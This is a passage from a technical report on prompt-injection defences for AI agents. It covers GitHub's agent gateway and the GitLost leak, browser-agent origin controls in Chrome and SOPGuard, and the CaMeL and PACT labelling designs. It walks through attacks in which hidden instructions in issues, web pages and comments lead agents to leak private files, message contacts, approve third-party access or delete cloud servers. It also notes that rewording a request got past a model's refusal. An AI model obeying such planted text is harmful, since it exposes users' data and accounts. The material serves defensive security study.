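The rule in the table's last row is stricter than SAMOS's check at write time, which depends on what the agent has read. Under the DIFC rule as GitHub Next states it, the agent needs the `payroll` tag before it can read payroll files, so it could not comment in public even in a run where it never opened one. An owner would have to give the public job to a different agent.

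When GitHub Next described this model, GitHub enforced only part of it. The gateway enforced integrity on reads. It also labelled and tracked data from private repositories, but did not stop that data from reaching an unauthorised destination. GitHub Next said that integrity filtering "cannot prevent leaks across repos". In the payroll example, the gateway would have removed the stranger's issue but allowed the public comment.

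### The guard and the reference monitor

A component that GitHub calls a guard translates GitHub's records into tags. Each guard contains all the knowledge specific to one data source. The GitHub guard has rules that tag a collaborator's review comment as approved and a commit on the default branch as merged. It inspects each call's arguments and the metadata in the response, then returns tags. Like FIDES, it can therefore label public and private results from the same tool differently.

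A second component, the reference monitor, compares the sets and allows, blocks or filters the call. It treats tags as arbitrary strings and contains no rules about GitHub, so adding a source such as Jira, a tool for tracking work, requires a new guard but no change to the monitor. The monitor stays small enough to check carefully, but it cannot correct a guard that assigns the wrong tag.

The gateway does not filter sources this way if they have no guard. In March, GitHub (2026) added a policy for the other servers behind the gateway, including tools that fetch web pages and control a browser. GitHub said the effect was to filter only GitHub inputs and leave outputs to other servers unrestricted. A hidden instruction on a web page, as in the web-summary example, would have reached the model whatever minimum the owner had set for GitHub content.

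### Safe outputs: a separate stage for writing

The agent has read-only access to GitHub. To post a comment or open a pull request, it submits a proposal to a server called safe outputs. After the agent has finished, a separate job with its own permissions carries out the proposals that the workflow allows. If the workflow allows only comments, an injected instruction cannot make it change code. A threat-detection job also scans the proposals for suspicious content before anything is published.

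Threat detection does not always block a pull request. GitHub's *feat* (2026), the page for a July change to the product's own code, includes an automated notice that the detection engine had produced no result. Because the job was in warn mode, the system created the proposed pull request anyway and attached a caution asking for manual review.

The gateway also controls what safe outputs may receive. According to its user guide, GitHub's *MCP Gateway*, each output server has a list of the secrecy tags it accepts, and this list must match the repositories the agent may read. If the agent may read all repositories, the list is `*`, which accepts everything. If the agent may read only the website and payroll repositories, the list has a tag for each.

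This list alone would not keep payroll data off the website. The list has a payroll tag because the agent is allowed to read payroll, and safe outputs would accept a comment containing payroll data even on a public page. To stop the leak, the gateway would also need to check who can read the destination.

### How GitLost worked

Noma disclosed its attack on 6 July 2026. Levi's *GitLost* describes a workflow that started whenever someone was assigned to an issue. The agent read the issue's title and body and replied with a comment. It could also read other repositories in the same organisation, including private ones. Noma tested the attack on its own repositories, one public and one private.

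The issue looked like a sales executive's follow-up to a meeting. It listed a few open items, including a small design request and a question about the contents of the public repository's README. The last item asked for the private repository's README. The agent fetched both files and answered every question in a public comment. The private file, which MCP Directory quotes, held only a title and a few words of description, but the agent could have posted any file its token could read.

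Levi says GitHub's guardrails were meant to prevent this, but that the researchers got past them by trying variations. The version that worked used a connecting word to present the request as one more item in the list. Expert Insights' *Researchers Trick Misconfigured GitHub AI Agent Into Leaking a Private Repo* (2026) adds that the model refused the same instruction when it came alone. The published run proves that the leak can happen, but Levi gives no count of attempts or successes for either wording, so the evidence that one word made the difference is weak.

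The reports disagree about some details. Expert Insights identifies the agent as GitHub Copilot, but the workflow file that MCP Directory reproduces specifies Claude Opus 4.6. Levi writes that the model reframed its answer instead of refusing, while MCP Directory attributes the same failure to the threat-detection job. Levi also says an automation assigned the issue, while MCP Directory says the researchers assigned it themselves. An outside attacker would have to wait for a person or an automation in the organisation to assign the issue, although Levi reports that the attack also worked with other triggers.

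The questions about the two READMEs were almost identical in form, and answering questions in issues was the workflow's job, so a filter that looked for commands or hostile wording had little to detect. The two files differed in who was allowed to read them, which is what a secrecy label records.

### Which controls were active

MCP Directory took the settings in this table from Noma's public workflow files.

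| Control | State in Noma's workflow | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| GitHub server's access | Read-only, with a token that could read the private repository | The agent could not change the private repository but could read it |
| Integrity filter | Present, with the minimum level and the permitted repositories filled in at run time | The private README got through; the published files do not show whether the filter should have removed the issue |
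| Firewall and container | Active | No effect, because the text left through GitHub itself |
| Safe outputs | Comments only, accepting data from any repository | The separate job posted the private text |
| Threat detection | Active, according to MCP Directory | The comment went out |

GitHub's *MCP Gateway Specification* also requires the gateway to keep servers from sharing credentials or calling each other's tools. This did not prevent the leak either, because the agent itself took the text from the GitHub server and submitted it to safe outputs.

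MCP Directory counts the integrity filter among the defences that failed, but it may not have failed, because the published reports don't identify the GitHub account that opened the issue. If the researchers used the repository owner's account, the issue was approved and the filter correctly let it through. If they used an account with no connection to the project, the issue's level was `none`, and the default minimum for a public repository should have removed it from any GitHub call unless the researchers had lowered that minimum. It is also unclear whether the agent fetched the issue's text with a GitHub call, which the gateway would filter, or received it directly from the event that started the workflow.

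Noma's demonstration shows that a request in an issue can cause a leak once the agent has read it. It doesn't show that a stranger's issue gets past the default filter, so it doesn't establish Noma's claim that an attacker needed no access at all. But a team that wants an agent to answer questions from the public has to let strangers' issues in, either by lowering the minimum or by approving them one by one. With the minimum at `none`, the filter wouldn't block an attacker's issue.

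### GitHub's response

Noma told GitHub about the flaw before publishing. According to The Next Web's *‘GitLost’*, GitHub did not respond to questions from The Register, a technology news site. Noma had proposed a warning in the documentation about sharing keys between repositories, but GitHub had not added it. MCP Directory had found no code fix or public statement when it published its article.

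By 12 July, however, the gateway had defaults that would interrupt the attack. When a workflow belongs to a public repository, the gateway now lets the agent read only public repositories, even if its token allows more. It would block GitLost's request for the private README, so the agent could not leak it. Another default takes the destination's visibility into account when the agent writes.

The change GitHub merged that day lets owners switch off both protections by setting `private-to-public-flows` to `allow`, though the compiler rejects this setting in strict mode. Owners can instead name particular servers, which exempts those servers only from the check on destinations. GitHub's pages do not mention GitLost or give the protections' start date, so it is unclear whether GitHub added them in response to Noma.

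Limiting reads by repository is cruder than the DIFC rules. Like SAMOS, it stops an agent from using private code to investigate a public bug report. An owner who needs the agent to do this must turn on the exception and rely on the token's scope and on review of what the agent posts.

### Critical vulnerability or misconfiguration

Noma called GitLost a critical vulnerability, and SecurityWeek's *Critical Vulnerability Exposes GitHub Agentic Workflows to Prompt Injection* repeated the term. GitLost has no CVE number, the usual identifier for a publicly known software flaw. Several developers replied on Noma's test issue that there was no flaw in GitHub. The researchers had created a token that could read private repositories and given it to an agent that answered public issues. One Hacker News commenter compared this to running outsiders' code in a job that holds company secrets.

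The documentation supports the critics on the facts. GitHub's *Frequently Asked Questions* says that a workflow can read other repositories only if the owner supplies a token and configures the workflow to use it. The permissions declared in Noma's workflow file covered only its own repository. One of the developers also quoted GitHub's advice to limit access to the "minimum set of repositories needed". Following that advice would have protected an owner from this attack without any labels.

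MCP Directory answers that a demonstration has to create the conditions it is testing, and that some real organisations have probably created them too. It gives no count, but the guess is reasonable because GitHub promotes working across repositories. GitHub's announcement of the public preview quotes a customer praising "changes that span multiple repositories", and its *Using at Scale in Organizations* directs owners to instructions for setting up the necessary access.

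Levi's diagnosis is closer to the critics' than the word "critical" suggests. In SC Media's *'GitLost' prompt injection leaks private repos via GitHub Agentic Workflows*, Levi blames a mismatch between where the agent's permissions apply and where its inputs come from. Another Hacker News commenter, quoted by MCP Directory, would remove the mismatch by never giving an agent permissions that the person it is answering lacks. This is the rule of thumb about dropping privileges that David C cites, and it would barely limit an agent that only answers public issues. InfoQ's *Indirect Prompt Injection Exploits GitHub's AI Agent to Leak Private Repository Data* quotes a technology executive, Vijendra Malhotra, who draws the harsher conclusion that owners should treat everything in a private repository that an agent can read as one well-written issue away from being public.

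"Critical" overstates what Noma showed, which was one leak between its own repositories, using a token it had chosen, with no reported success rate. Calling the leak only a misconfiguration understates GitHub's responsibility. The gateway was already tracking which data came from private repositories, and GitHub had acknowledged that the gateway did not act on that information. The later defaults also show that the gateway can stop this leak even when the owner supplies an overly broad token.

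## Browser agents: the web origin as a label

GitHub's gateway needs a guard with detailed rules about authors and repositories before it can label anything. A web browser already labels every page it loads with the page's origin, and browsers have used origins for 30 years to keep websites apart. An agent built into the browser can carry data from one site to another. In December 2025, Google announced a design for Chrome that uses origins to limit which sites an agent may read and act on.

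A browser agent works mostly by opening pages, clicking and typing. Each of these actions is a tool call that the browser carries out, so the browser can serve as the gateway.

### What the same-origin policy keeps apart

An origin combines three parts of a page's address: the scheme (secure or insecure web traffic), the host name and the port number. In the notation of Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Same-Origin Policy for Agentic Browsers*, the origin of a page w is

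o(w) = (scheme(w), host(w), port(w))

Two pages in different folders of one site share an origin. The HTTPS and HTTP versions of a page have different origins, as do versions with and without "www" in the host name.

Under the same-origin policy, a script on one origin cannot read data from a page on another. If a user has a hostile page open in one tab and their bank's site in another, the hostile page's code cannot read the balance. The policy also applies when one page embeds another in an iframe, a window within the page that often holds an advert. Because the policy restricts only scripts, the user can still copy an account number from one tab and paste it into another.

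Like the user, an agent can read the bank's page, keep the text in its context and later type it into a form on another site. No script has crossed between origins, so the browser's same-origin check never runs. If the second site contains an injected request for the account number, written in plain English, the agent can disclose a number that the same-origin policy would have stopped the site's scripts from reading.

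### Seven browsers compared

Roesner and Kohlbrenner tested seven agentic browsers at the University of Washington in January and February 2026 for *Agentic Browsers and the Same-Origin Policy* (2026). Each part of their test pages gave a different fact about the animals that a person called Alice likes. Only the page embedded in an iframe mentioned horses, so an agent that included horses in its answer had read the iframe. The researchers also tested whether agents could read other tabs, type on pages, and remember earlier sites.

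They tested OpenAI's ChatGPT Atlas both with and without Agent Mode, the setting that lets it act on pages.

| Browser agent | Read an iframe from another origin | Read a tab from another origin | Typed on a page when the user asked | Typed what a page told it to |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT Atlas, Agent Mode | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| ChatGPT Atlas, without Agent Mode | No | Through chat memory | With permission | With permission |
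| Chrome with Gemini | Yes | With permission | Yes, after a late January update | No |
| Claude for Chrome | Yes | With permission | Yes | No |
| Perplexity Comet | Yes | No | Yes, except passwords | No |
| Edge with Copilot | No | Yes | No | No |
| Brave Leo AI | No | With permission | No | No |
| Firefox AI Mode | No | No | No | No |

A "no" in the table means that the agent did not perform the action in the tests. In some cases the browser made the action impossible, while in others the model refused and might comply if an attacker phrased the request better.

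Roesner and Kohlbrenner demonstrated a complete data theft on Atlas in Agent Mode. The user asked for a summary of a page that embedded a second page from another origin. An instruction on the outer page told the agent to include the embedded page and enter the summary in a form. The agent did so, and the form submitted itself to the attacker's server. Sites that hold secrets usually block embedding or do not receive the user's login cookies when embedded. The attack also worked in the other direction, taking data from the outer page through the embedded one, which is more worrying because the embedded page could be an advert.

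The injection was simplified, and OpenAI declined the report because it lacked a full end-to-end attack. But the demonstration shows that once the model followed the page's instructions, nothing else in Atlas kept the two origins separate.

Chrome with Gemini, Claude for Chrome and Comet could read iframes from other origins and type on pages, the two capabilities needed for the same attack, but their models refused the simple injection. Claude for Chrome carries an additional risk because, as an extension, it can run its own code inside any page.

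An agent's memory can also mix information from different origins without any injection. When the researchers asked Comet what animals Alice liked, it combined facts from several sites into one answer. In the same way, an agent could later give the user a false phone number from a phishing page as the bank's own.

The researchers warned all the vendors before publishing. In a later University of Washington news article, Roesner reported good discussions with Google, Microsoft and Brave, but according to the article, there is no clear way yet to solve the problem without reducing what the agents can do. Firefox's agent was the least risky of the seven and also the least capable. OpenAI scheduled Atlas, the browser used in the demonstration, to stop working on 9 August 2026 and directed its users to a desktop app and a Chrome extension. The shutdown is not evidence that these replacements keep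 origins apart.

### Chrome's Agent Origin Sets

An agent that obeyed the same-origin policy strictly would be of little use, because many tasks involve several sites. Parker (2025), in *Architecting Security for Agentic Capabilities in Chrome*, gives the example of collecting ingredients on one site and filling a shopping cart on another. Chrome's design therefore gives each session a limited set of origins, which Google calls Agent Origin Sets. There are two kinds:

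- **Read-only origins:** Gemini may receive content from these sites.
- **Read-writable origins:** Gemini may also click and type on these sites.

If an iframe's origin is in neither set, Chrome withholds the iframe's content from the model.

The main model, called the planner, can propose a new origin but cannot add it. Chrome adds the origin and opens the page only if a gating function finds the origin relevant to the user's task. The gating function is a second instance of Gemini that receives no untrusted web content. It also checks the destination when a page directs the agent to a new origin. The planner may use tabs that the user has shared, but it still needs approval to add any origin.

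This is looser than the same-origin policy because data can move from any origin the agent may read to any origin where it may write. Suppose the agent may read a recipe site, a review site and a supermarket site, but may write only to the supermarket. Data can then cross between origins along two paths, from the recipe site to the supermarket and from the review site to the supermarket. If the agent could write to all three, there would be six paths.

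A separate model, the User Alignment Critic, checks each action the planner proposes before Chrome carries it out. The critic receives only metadata about the action, not the text of the page, and rejects the action if it doesn't serve the user's goal. After a rejection, the planner can try another plan or, if it keeps failing, return control to the user. Parker says the dual-LLM pattern and CaMeL, a research design from Google DeepMind, partly inspired the critic.

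The isolation prevents a hidden instruction from reaching the critic directly. But the instruction may already have influenced the planner, which writes the proposal that the critic judges. The critic also has less information, so it may miss a bad action that looks routine.

Chrome also asks the user for confirmation before the agent opens certain sensitive sites, such as banks, and before it signs in with a password stored in Google Password Manager. The agent should also pause before it buys something, sends a message or takes another consequential step.

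### Ordering the ingredients for a recipe

Suppose a user asks the agent to order the ingredients for a lasagne recipe from a supermarket where the user has an account. A stranger has left a comment under the recipe with a hidden instruction to open the user's webmail and post the newest email as a reply. Under the full design, the task would go like this:

1. The planner proposes the recipe site and the supermarket. The gating function approves the first as read-only and the second as read-writable.
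2. Chrome gives the planner the recipe page without an advert's iframe, whose origin is in neither set. The comment gets through because it has the same origin as the recipe.
3. If the planner follows the comment, it proposes opening the webmail site. The gating function should refuse, because ordering groceries does not require email.
4. If the gating function wrongly approves the webmail site, the planner can read the email. Chrome still stops it from posting a reply, because the recipe site is read-only. It does not stop the planner from pasting the email into the supermarket's delivery notes.
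5. At the supermarket, the planner proposes adding pasta and cheese to the basket, and the critic approves. If the comment had also asked for a gift card, the critic should reject that item.
6. At the payment page, the agent pauses so that the user can check the basket and finish the purchase.

Some of these steps rely on ordinary code and others on a model's judgement.

| Decision | Made by |
|---|---|
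| Is this origin relevant to the task? | A model, the gating function |
| Is this origin in the set that the agent may read or write to? | Code |
| Does this action serve the user's goal? | A model, the critic |
| Is an address that the planner wrote a known, public one? | Code |
| Is this site on the list of sensitive sites? | Code |
| Is this action consequential enough to need confirmation? | Partly a model |
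| Does this page contain an injection? | A model, a classifier that runs alongside the planner |

The address check prevents the planner from leaking data in a web address it makes up. The origin check is also reliable, but it enforces limits that a model sets. In FIDES, a developer sets the limits before the agent runs. Chrome cannot rely on preset limits because a user may ask for anything on any site, so a model has to set them for each task. Parker writes that the agent "will try to pause" before sensitive actions, which is weaker than a guarantee.

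### What has shipped, and the attacks of 2026

Google launched the agent, called auto browse, in January 2026. According to The Decoder's *Google's new Chrome AI agent is supposed to book trips*, it was available only to US subscribers on either of two paid plans.

Parker said that the first version would track only the read-writable set. In that version, the agent could write on any site it was allowed to use, so Chrome would not block the reply in step 4. *Future Mode Part 2* (Berschadski, 2026), an August post for business customers, describes the critic, the limits on origins and the confirmations, but not a separate read-only set, so it is unclear whether Google has added one.

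The simpler version may also explain why Gemini could read iframes from other origins in the University of Washington tests. But the researchers tested this by asking a question about a page, and the origin sets may not apply to questions.

In August 2026 the security company Zenity presented attacks on five AI browsers and extensions at the Black Hat conference. The researchers hid instructions in calendar invitations, emails and social media posts. SC Media's *Agentic anarchy* reports that the researchers made Gemini in Chrome delete servers in an Amazon Web Services account. An action this consequential should require confirmation, but the article does not explain what the user had asked for or which of Chrome's checks ran.

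Chrome resisted some of the other attacks. The researchers could not make Gemini interfere with the user's local files, and they got it to open a malicious address only by disguising the address. Google was the only one of the five companies to patch every flaw that Zenity reported.

SC Media judged Chrome the best protected of the five, while Gulf News' *WhatsApp warning* says the researchers chose Atlas. Neither article gives success rates that could show which browser was better protected.

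Gulf News also describes a working injection, which the University of Washington study lacked. The user asked Atlas to sign up for a newsletter through a link on X. Hidden text on the linked page told the agent to open the user's WhatsApp account and message every contact, and it did. The attack let one site act on another through the agent, which the same-origin policy exists to prevent. A gating function like Chrome's might have stopped this, since a newsletter sign-up does not require WhatsApp.

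Attackers can also bypass the planner. The Hacker News' *New Chrome Vulnerability Let Malicious Extensions Escalate Privileges via Gemini Panel* (2026) describes a flaw that let a malicious browser extension run its own code in Chrome's Gemini panel. Google patched it in January. Limits on what the planner may read or write do not address such attacks.

Google's *Mirror Dimension for Agents* describes the private copy of the web on which Google tests auto browse. Google's engineers can put injections in a simulated site's text, images or accessibility labels at any point in a task. Neither Parker nor Berschadski gives an attack success rate, so there is little public evidence of how much each layer contributes.

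### Labelling the data as well as the site

Chrome's sets determine where an agent may go, but they do not record which site a sentence came from. Trail of Bits' *Lack of isolation in agentic browsers resurfaces old vulnerabilities* (2026) recommends extending the same-origin policy to agents. Wang and colleagues built a version of this called SOPGuard for BrowserOS, an open-source agentic browser.

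SOPGuard stores the origin of everything the agent reads. When the agent writes something new, such as a summary, SOPGuard gives it the origins of all the material used to produce it. Before the agent types a text x on a page w, SOPGuard checks whether every origin in the text's set of origins, O(x), matches the page's origin, o(w). If any differs, SOPGuard asks the user to approve or deny the action.

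SOPGuard prompts the agent's own model to list the sources it used for each text, because assuming that every text depends on everything the agent has read would cause the same over-tainting as in FIDES. The labels therefore depend on a model that an attacker may have influenced. With the two stronger models tested, the predicted and true sets of origins overlapped by at least 95.5% on average.

Wang and colleagues created a benchmark, SOPBench, to measure the problem. The agent first handles private data on one site, such as a bank or pharmacy, and then works on a second site that contains an injection. A run counts as a violation only if the agent writes exactly the data the attacker wanted. The benchmark did not include Chrome. Atlas, running GPT-5.5, leaked the data in 99 of 150 runs, and BrowserOS leaked it at widely varying rates. Adding SOPGuard cut the rate in BrowserOS to zero and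 made tasks take 2% to 6% longer. Attacks also aimed at corrupting the labels succeeded slightly more often but needed many more attempts.

In the lasagne task, SOPGuard would detect that the email came from the webmail site and ask the user before the agent pasted it into the delivery notes. Chrome's sets would allow this once both sites were approved. But SOPGuard would also interrupt legitimate steps. It would ask before the agent typed "ricotta" into the supermarket's search box, because the word came from the recipe site. A user who had to approve every ingredient might soon stop reading the questions.

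### One origin, many authors

Both designs treat an origin as a single source, but a reputable shop's site also carries reviews by strangers. Chrome can leave out an advert in an iframe because it normally has its own origin, whereas a review is part of the shop's page and has the shop's origin. Parker lists user reviews among the places where injections can appear, and Khodayari and colleagues found real injections in comments.

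GitHub's gateway can treat two comments on the same page differently because GitHub supplies each author's name and standing. Most web pages don't give the browser this information in a standard form, and the origin only identifies who served the text, not who wrote it.

Wang and colleagues tested attackers with both kinds of access. The attacker controlled the whole page on imitation Google Forms pages but could only post on imitation Reddit pages. With GPT-5.4 and handwritten injections, BrowserOS leaked data to the forms in 81% to 100% of runs, depending on the kind of private data, and to Reddit in 3% to 42%. With automatically optimised injections, the Reddit figures rose to between 31% and 73%. Forms are meant to collect information, so control of the page may not explain the whole difference. The Reddit results still show that an attacker does not need to own the site.

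Filtering out the hostile text is difficult. Wang and colleagues tested five injection detectors, and none had low rates of both missed attacks and false alarms. WARD, for example, caught at least 98% of the hostile pages but also flagged 26% to 47% of the clean ones.

An origin can also be too narrow a label. A shop may use one host name for its products and another for payment, so an ordinary purchase crosses origins even though the same company runs both. Chrome's gating function can allow this. A system that compares origins strictly, such as SOPGuard, would prompt the user when the agent copied an order number from one host to the other.

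### Hints from the site's own developer

The site's developer is better placed than the browser to identify text that came from strangers. WebMCP, which Google is testing in Chrome, gives developers a way to identify it for the agent. It lets a website offer tools directly to an agent in the browser, so a shop could provide a search tool instead of making the agent find and fill in the search box.

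In its guidance for site developers, Google (2026) describes three hints that they can attach to a tool:

- `untrustedContentHint` marks a tool that returns users' posts or data from outside sources.
- `readOnlyHint` marks a tool that changes nothing, as in MCP.
- `consequentialHint` marks a tool with significant effects, such as booking travel or transferring money, so that the agent or browser can ask for confirmation.

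A shop could offer one tool for product details and another for reviews, and mark only the reviews tool as untrusted. This would separate two levels of trust within one origin. The first hint is also more precise than MCP's `openWorldHint`, because it covers only incoming text.

Google's companion guidance for agent developers (2026) recommends applying spotlighting to output marked as untrusted, so that the model treats the text as data. One method wraps the text in tags, but an attacker who guesses the closing tag can escape them. Another encodes the text in Base64, which prevents this but makes the text about a third longer. The agent should also assume that a tool changes something unless its description or `readOnlyHint` clearly marks it as read-only.

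The untrusted hint therefore changes what the model is told but does not itself block any action. Spotlighting had only a modest effect in the SARA study. A browser's policy engine could also use the hint, for example to require approval for purchases once the agent has read any reviews, but Google's guidance does not require this.

A hostile site can omit the hint, or put an injection in a tool's name or description. Google's sample instruction for agents tells the model to treat all WebMCP output as untrusted, which avoids relying on the site. This is safer, but it no longer distinguishes product details from reviews.

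### When the site is right and the value is wrong

An attacker can also misuse a site that the task requires. *The Agent Clicks Approve* (Hossen, 2026) tested agents built on an open-source browser framework, using Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5.5. In one scenario, the user asked only for a summary of a page about a billing system. A note on the page said work was blocked until someone cleared an access review, and linked to a consent page on another origin. The agent followed the link and approved a third party's access to the user's account.

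In the other scenario, the user asked the agent to complete any pending setup tasks in a guide. The guide contained an attacker's web address, and the agent registered it to receive the account's billing events. Without a defence, the unauthorised action went through in all 73 attack runs across both scenarios. Even with an added instruction that only the user's task could authorise such approvals, 7 of 10 consent attacks succeeded against Claude Haiku 4.5.

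Hossen then gave the receiving service a list, fixed before the agent started, of exactly what the user's task authorised. The agents still sent the unauthorised request in all 70 attack runs with this check, and the service rejected every one. It accepted the request in all 73 runs where the user had asked for the action. The test pages had no login or second confirmation, and Hossen did not test Chrome.

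Chrome's gating function could reasonably refuse the consent page, since the user wanted only a summary. The settings page in the second scenario is a harder case, because the user asked for setup work that belongs on that page. The attacker supplied only the address typed into the form. To catch this, a check has to cover where the address came from as well as which site receives it.

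## CaMeL and PACT: labels on individual values and arguments

A label on a whole session or a whole site cannot single out one value, such as the web address the attacker supplied in Hossen's second scenario. CaMeL (Capabilities for Machine Learning), which researchers at Google DeepMind and ETH Zurich published in 2025, keeps a label on every value the agent handles. PACT (Provenance-Aware Capability Contracts), from May 2026, sets a separate rule for each argument of a tool, so a web page may supply an email's text but not its recipient.

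### A plan written before the agent reads anything

CaMeL builds on the Dual LLM pattern, in which the planning model reads no untrusted text and a quarantined model with no tools reads it instead. *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks* (Willison, 2025) explains a flaw that CaMeL's designers found in this pattern. Suppose a user asks an agent to send Bob the document he requested at the last meeting, and Bob's address and the document's name are in the meeting notes. The planning model never reads the notes, so an injection in them cannot add a step. But the quarantined model has to extract Bob's address from the notes, and the injection can make it return the attacker's address instead. The agent then uses the intended tool to send the correct document to the attacker.

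CaMeL's planner writes the whole task as a short program, in a restricted form of Python, using only the user's request. For the web-summary task, the program might be:

```
page = fetch_page(address_from_request)
summary = ask_quarantined_model("Summarise this page", page)
send_email(recipient=ana_address, body=summary)
```

An interpreter, which is ordinary code, runs the program and makes the tool calls. Unlike an ordinary agent loop, the program records that `summary` depends on `page` and that Ana's address does not, so the interpreter can label them differently.

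Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026), in *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, call the resulting property control-flow integrity. The agent can make only the calls in a plan based on the user's instruction and other trusted information, such as tool descriptions. Untrusted data may determine which branch of the plan runs, but it cannot add a branch. No line of the program above opens the salary file, so the hidden text on the page cannot make the agent open it. The property depends on trustworthy tool descriptions, because the planner reads them.

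The design also improves privacy, because the company that hosts the planning model never receives the contents of the user's files or email. Extracting an address is easier than planning, so a smaller quarantined model could do that work on the user's own computer.

### Sources and readers on every value

*CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026) describes CaMeL's labels, which CaMeL calls capabilities. Each one records a value's sources and who may read the value. In the web-summary program, the page's source is an outside website, and the summary inherits that source. The source of Ana's address is the user.

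Before each tool call, the interpreter runs a policy, which is a Python function that receives the tool's name, its arguments and their capabilities, and returns a decision with a reason. In Willison's example, the agent can send an email without asking the user only if the recipient's address is trusted. The agent would send the summary to Ana without asking, because the user supplied that address. Bob's address comes from the meeting notes, so the agent would ask the user first.

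The agent would ask the same question if the notes were honest. A payment raises the same difficulty. In one AgentDojo task, the agent has to pay a bill stored in a file. A planner can predict both calls, reading the file and sending the money, but the payee and the amount come from the file. One of Nikolaou and colleagues' sample rules forbids a payment if either value is tainted. If the file counts as untrusted, the rule blocks payment of a genuine bill as well as a forged one.

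Someone has to write and update these policies. The CaMeL paper, which Willison quotes, lists this as a limitation, along with the risk that users tire of approving actions. It also says that prompt injection attacks "are not fully solved".

Because the plan is a program, software can check it before it runs. CaMeL applies its policies one call at a time, so a long task can fail at its last step. Nikolaou and colleagues' extension, CaMeLoT, translates the plan into a finite-state machine and has a model checker search it for a path that breaks a rule. If the checker finds one, the planner receives it and tries to repair the plan before any tool runs. CaMeLoT can also enforce rules about a whole run, such as requiring the agent to eventually close any incident ticket it opens. It allows for any number of passes through a loop, so it sometimes rejects a safe plan. Rules that depend on actual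 values or lists of readers can still be checked only when the program runs.

*Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) argues that Python is a poor basis for strong guarantees, because features such as dynamic typing and exceptions make programs hard to analyse. It recommends a purpose-built language with bounded loops and simple conditions.

### Tasks that a fixed plan cannot finish

A program can branch only for situations the planner foresees, so it cannot handle a checkout page that unexpectedly requires a login, or a web page where the figures the user wants are behind a second link. An ordinary agent would read the page and change its plan.

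*AgentDyn* (Li, Wen and colleagues, 2026) is a benchmark of 60 such tasks, which take 7.1 steps on average, about twice as many as AgentDojo's tasks. CaMeL completed none of them with any of the four models in the main comparison, whereas GPT-4o without a defence completed 53%. No attack succeeded against CaMeL, but this is weak evidence of security because the agent never finished a task.

How much this matters depends on how often people ask for such tasks. Li, Wen and colleagues count only 6 of AgentDojo's 97 tasks as needing replanning. Costa and colleagues classified the same tasks when testing FIDES, and their percentages work out to about 20 tasks where the right tool calls depend on what the agent reads. The additional tasks may be ones where a planner could write the branches in advance. Neither count comes from a sample of real users' requests.

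### CaMeL's scores on AgentDojo

Willison quotes CaMeL's designers as saying that it "effectively solves" AgentDojo. According to Peters-Gill and colleagues, one of whom also worked on CaMeL, the original tests showed much better security than spotlighting or tool filtering, with a modest drop in completed tasks.

Developers of three rival defences have since run CaMeL on AgentDojo, and most of their results show a larger drop in performance. *SecureClaw* (2026) used the released code through an adapter. The other two tests are in *The Granularity Mismatch in Agent Security* (Fan, Li and colleagues, 2026), which presents PACT, and *PACE* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026), which presents a later system of the same name. For PACE, the table gives the success rate of the most effective group of attacks.

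| Test of CaMeL | Model | Attack success | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| SecureClaw | One configuration | 0% | 29.9% |
| Fan and colleagues | Five models | 0% | 11.3–30.9% |
| Li, Wang and colleagues | Qwen-3.8-27B | 0.3% | 35.1% |
| Li, Wang and colleagues | DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 28.1% | 60.0% |
| Li, Wang and colleagues | GPT-5.6 Luna | 36.1% | 57.0% |

The zeros are expected from the design. The last two attack rates are hard to reconcile with a planner that never reads tool results, so they may reflect how Li, Wang and colleagues adapted CaMeL or which policies they set.

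In Fan and colleagues' test, the model Qwen-plus completed 60.8% of tasks without a defence and 29.9% with CaMeL. Li, Wen and colleagues counted few AgentDojo tasks that require replanning, so most of that drop probably has other causes, such as faulty programs or strict policies. A better planning model would help with faulty programs but not with strict policies.

### PACT's contract for each argument

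In PACT, the agent reads each result and chooses its next call as usual, and a monitor checks each call just before it runs. Without a fixed plan, the agent can replan, but the monitor has no program that shows where each value came from.

Every tool has a contract that assigns a role to each of its arguments. The six roles have different default requirements for trust.

| Role | Typical arguments | Least trusted source allowed by default |
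|---|---|---|
| `target` | Recipient, web address, file path, account | USER |
| `command` | Shell command, query that changes data | USER or TRUSTED, depending on the tool |
| `credential` | Password, API key | TRUSTED |
| `content` | Message body, summary, report | EXTERNAL, if the contract permits it |
| `selector` | Item identifier, search filter | Depends on the tool |
| `control` | Setting such as "overwrite" | A cautious default |

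The levels of trust, from highest to lowest, are

TRUSTED > USER > TOOL_OUTPUT > EXTERNAL

TRUSTED marks constants that the agent framework generates, and USER marks what the user wrote. TOOL_OUTPUT marks structured results from internal tools. EXTERNAL marks content from web pages, emails, retrieved files and outside services.

Each value v has a tag with three parts: the set of its origins O, its trust level τ, and a set B of obligations, which are conditions that some trusted procedure still has to settle. When the agent combines two values, PACT merges their tags:

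merge(⟨O₁, τ₁, B₁⟩, ⟨O₂, τ₂, B₂⟩) = ⟨O₁ ∪ O₂, min(τ₁, τ₂), B₁ ∪ B₂⟩

The result keeps every origin and obligation, and takes the lower trust level. This is the join from the start of the report, with a list of origins added.

The contract gives each argument a minimum trust level τ_min, a set F of forbidden origins and a set R of obligations. Before a call runs, the monitor checks three conditions for every argument:

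τ(v) ≥ τ_min

O(v) ∩ F = ∅

B(v) ∪ R ⊆ Discharged

For each argument, the value must be trusted enough, none of its origins may be forbidden, and a trusted procedure must have discharged every obligation. If any argument fails a check, PACT blocks the call.

The check on origins can block a value even after a tool has raised its trust level. For example, when an internal tool reformats text from a web page, its contract may label the output TOOL_OUTPUT, which ranks above EXTERNAL. The web page is still among the output's origins, so a later tool that forbids web origins can reject the output. When Fan and colleagues switched off the tracking of origins across steps, security in a controlled test fell from 100% to 80%.

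PACT also allows exceptions through a limited form of endorsement. A trusted procedure can issue a certificate that names the one failed check it covers, the procedure, the roles in which the value may be used and a ceiling on the value's trust. For example, if a user confirms an address that the agent found on a web page, the certificate could let the address serve as a `target` with trust no higher than USER. The web page would remain among the address's origins, and the agent could not reuse the certificate to run the same text as a `command`.

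A developer who has not worked out what each argument does can start with a coarser contract. At level L0, PACT treats the call as one unit and requires TRUSTED for everything. L1 sets one threshold for all arguments, L2 uses roles, and L3 adds the exceptions. With correct labels, security in the tests was 100% at every level, while the share of legitimate actions allowed rose from 8.3% at L0 to 58.3% at L1 and 100% at L2.

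### The web-summary email, argument by argument

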